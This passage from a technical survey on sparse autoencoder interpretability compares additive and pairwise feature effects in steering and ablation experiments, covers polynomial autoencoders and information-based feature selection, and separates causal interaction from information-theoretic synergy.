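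The gain from adding pairs matters most for finding the best subset, because separate effects already ranked the subsets almost correctly. The subset with the highest predicted response fell short of the true best by an average of 2.7% of the range with separate effects and 0.5% with pairs. The gain also depends on having enough data to fit so many terms. With 160 subsets instead of 256, pairs improved the ranking in only nine of the 18 combinations.

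Pairs made a bigger difference in a steering test, in which the researchers added features instead of removing them. They took 16 features from an earlier study of Llama 3.1 8B, spread over 16 layers, tried 1,024 combinations, and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subject areas. Including pairs raised rank fidelity from 0.5874 to 0.7790 and reduced the unexplained share of the variance from 0.64 to 0.39. Rank fidelity rose in ten subject areas but fell in the other four, including law, where it dropped from 0.51 to 0.42.

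Some of these interactions may come from using accuracy as the response. Suppose the right answer scores 1.5 points below the leading wrong one, and each of two features raises the right answer's score by 1 point. The effects on the score add exactly. But the model answers correctly only with both features, so accuracy is 0 with neither feature or just one, and 1 with both, which gives an interaction of 1. The earlier tests avoided this problem by using the model's scores. Whether features interact therefore depends on the choice of response as well as the choice of units.

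### Interactions inside the autoencoder

An ordinary SAE rebuilds activations by adding features together. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, let features multiply as well. For two features with strengths z₁ and z₂, the reconstruction is

x̂ = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₁z₂b₁₂ + c,

where b₁₂ is a direction that appears only when both are active. Their example is the name Starbucks, which their autoencoder can represent with a "star" feature, a "coffee" feature and the product of the two. An ordinary SAE needs a separate Starbucks feature, or it can't distinguish the company from a sentence that happens to mention stars and coffee. With 16,384 features, there are about 134 million pairs, so the method builds all the pair directions from a small set of shared ones. It also includes products of three features.

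In four language models, the polynomial autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. Single features from them classified text better, with an average gain of about 8% in F1, a standard accuracy score. Koromilas and colleagues also checked whether the products merely record which features tend to appear together. The strength of a pair's product term had almost no correlation with how often the two features were active together (0.06), which shows that the products aren't just a count of common pairs. The covariance of ordinary SAE features did correlate strongly with how often they were active together (0.82), as expected, since covariance itself measures this.

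These interactions describe how features combine to form one layer's activations, whereas those of Ma and colleagues arise in later layers. Including products of features in the reconstruction can even make joint effects less additive. Suppose the rest of the network is linear, and the directions a₁, a₂ and b₁₂ add 1, 1 and 3 to the response when both features have strength 1. Ignoring the constant, the response is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either alone and 5 with both, so the interaction is 3. An ordinary SAE with features for "star", "coffee" and "Starbucks" could describe the same activations with separate effects of 1, 1 and 3, which add exactly. The polynomial autoencoder's features may be more meaningful, but someone who removed them one at a time would predict their joint effect less accurately.

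Koromilas and colleagues also report that the learned interactions can steer GPT-2. For each of 27 concepts, they added the directions of two features to the model's activations and checked how highly the model ranked a word for the combined concept. The polynomial autoencoder's directions did better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 concepts. This suggests that training with products improves the single-feature directions. But they did not add the product direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether product directions can steer the model.

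### Choosing features by their separate information

One can also choose features for steering without measuring interactions. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) starts with two sets of text, one that shows the desired behavior and one that doesn't. It scores each feature by the mutual information between whether the feature is active and which set the text came from. For example, a feature active 60% of the time in one set and 20% in the other has a score of 0.12 bits.

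The method adds these scores over all features and looks for a change to the activations that brings the total close to zero, so that the steered text resembles the desired text. This total is the numerator of r, the average degree of redundancy, so it counts redundant information repeatedly and leaves out synergy. A hundred copies of the feature above would have a total score of more than 12 bits, though a label with two values carries at most 1 bit. Unlike the scores, the selection step accounts for how much a new feature's direction overlaps with those already selected.

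Morise used the method to control which of seven kinds of question Llama 3.1 8B asked about a topic, such as questions about causes or evidence. The method outperformed an existing SAE steering method for six of the seven kinds, although prompting for the desired kind remained competitive for some. Useful steering therefore doesn't require a full decomposition. The experiments compare complete steering vectors, not the features within them, so they don't show whether the selected features' combined effect equals the sum of their individual effects.

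A more basic problem with choosing features by their information is that a feature can predict a behavior without affecting it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature most strongly associated with the behavior barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, but they also prove the point more generally. Ordinary prompts only show how the output changes along directions in which activations normally vary, and an intervention may move activations in a different direction.

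Guo and colleagues recommend using the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for a linear regression of the output on the feature's activity. But predictions from the gradient simply add up the effects of separate changes, so the predicted interaction is always 0. The gradient can help find features that matter individually, but measuring interactions still requires changing features together.

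### Effects can add while information is synergistic

Interaction and synergy are easy to confuse because the same formula can produce both. If g(S) is the mutual information between the units in S and a target, then g(neither) is 0 and the interaction is the net synergy, which is synergy minus redundancy. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) interprets game theory's notion of synergy in the same way. In the experiments above, however, g is the model's response to a change in its activations, so the interaction and the net synergy can disagree completely.

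In the earlier Gaussian example, Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise. Setting X₁ to 0 changes Y by −X₁ whatever the value of X₂, so the effects add exactly and the interaction is 0. Yet the synergy under MMI is 0.5 bits. According to *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* (2015), many researchers had expected that linear relationships like this could not produce synergy.

Barrett traces the net synergy to the logarithm in the definition of information. Learning either unit's value reduces the variance of Y by 1 and learning both reduces it by 2, so the reductions add exactly. But information depends on the ratio of variances, so reducing the variance from 2 to 1 gives more bits than reducing it from 3 to 2.

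Two variables can also interact without synergy. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are copies of the same fair bit, and the network multiplies them to produce Y. Either one determines Y, so the whole bit is redundant and there is no synergy. But when both are 1, setting either to 0 changes Y from 1 to 0, and setting the other to 0 as well has no further effect. The interaction is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

| How the network computes Y | Interaction when both units are 1 | Synergy under MMI |
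|---|---|---|
| Sum of two independent Gaussian units, plus noise | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| Product of two copies of a bit | 1 | 0 bits |
| Exclusive-or of two independent bits | −2 | 1 bit |

Synergy depends on which combinations of values normally occur, but removing a unit can create ones that may never occur normally. The two copied bits are always equal in normal operation, so an observer can't learn what the network would do if they differed.

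Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, draw a similar distinction between how a system works and the statistical patterns it produces. They use three on-off units linked only in pairs, with each link favoring opposite values. In the extreme case where the three never all agree, the six remaining patterns are equally likely. The three units then share 0.42 bits in total, but the information shared within each pair adds up to only 0.25 bits. Dependence among three units therefore doesn't require a mechanism that acts on all three at once.

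Interactions also depend on the choice of units. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, notes that leaving a variable out of a description can create an interaction among those that remain, and that adding one can reduce a group interaction to pairwise ones. For the exclusive-or, removing X₁ and X₂ gives an interaction of −2. If the units are instead V and W, where V equals the exclusive-or, removing V alone produces the whole effect and there is no interaction.

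Synergy is the information that two features provide together but neither provides alone, so it matters for a monitor that tries to predict a model's answer. Interaction matters for steering and ablation, because it determines whether testing features one at a time is enough to predict what happens when several change. The low SAR values of Ma and colleagues are evidence only about interaction. In the Gaussian sum, SAR would be exactly 0, but a monitor that read only one of the units would still miss 0.5 of the 0.792 bits.
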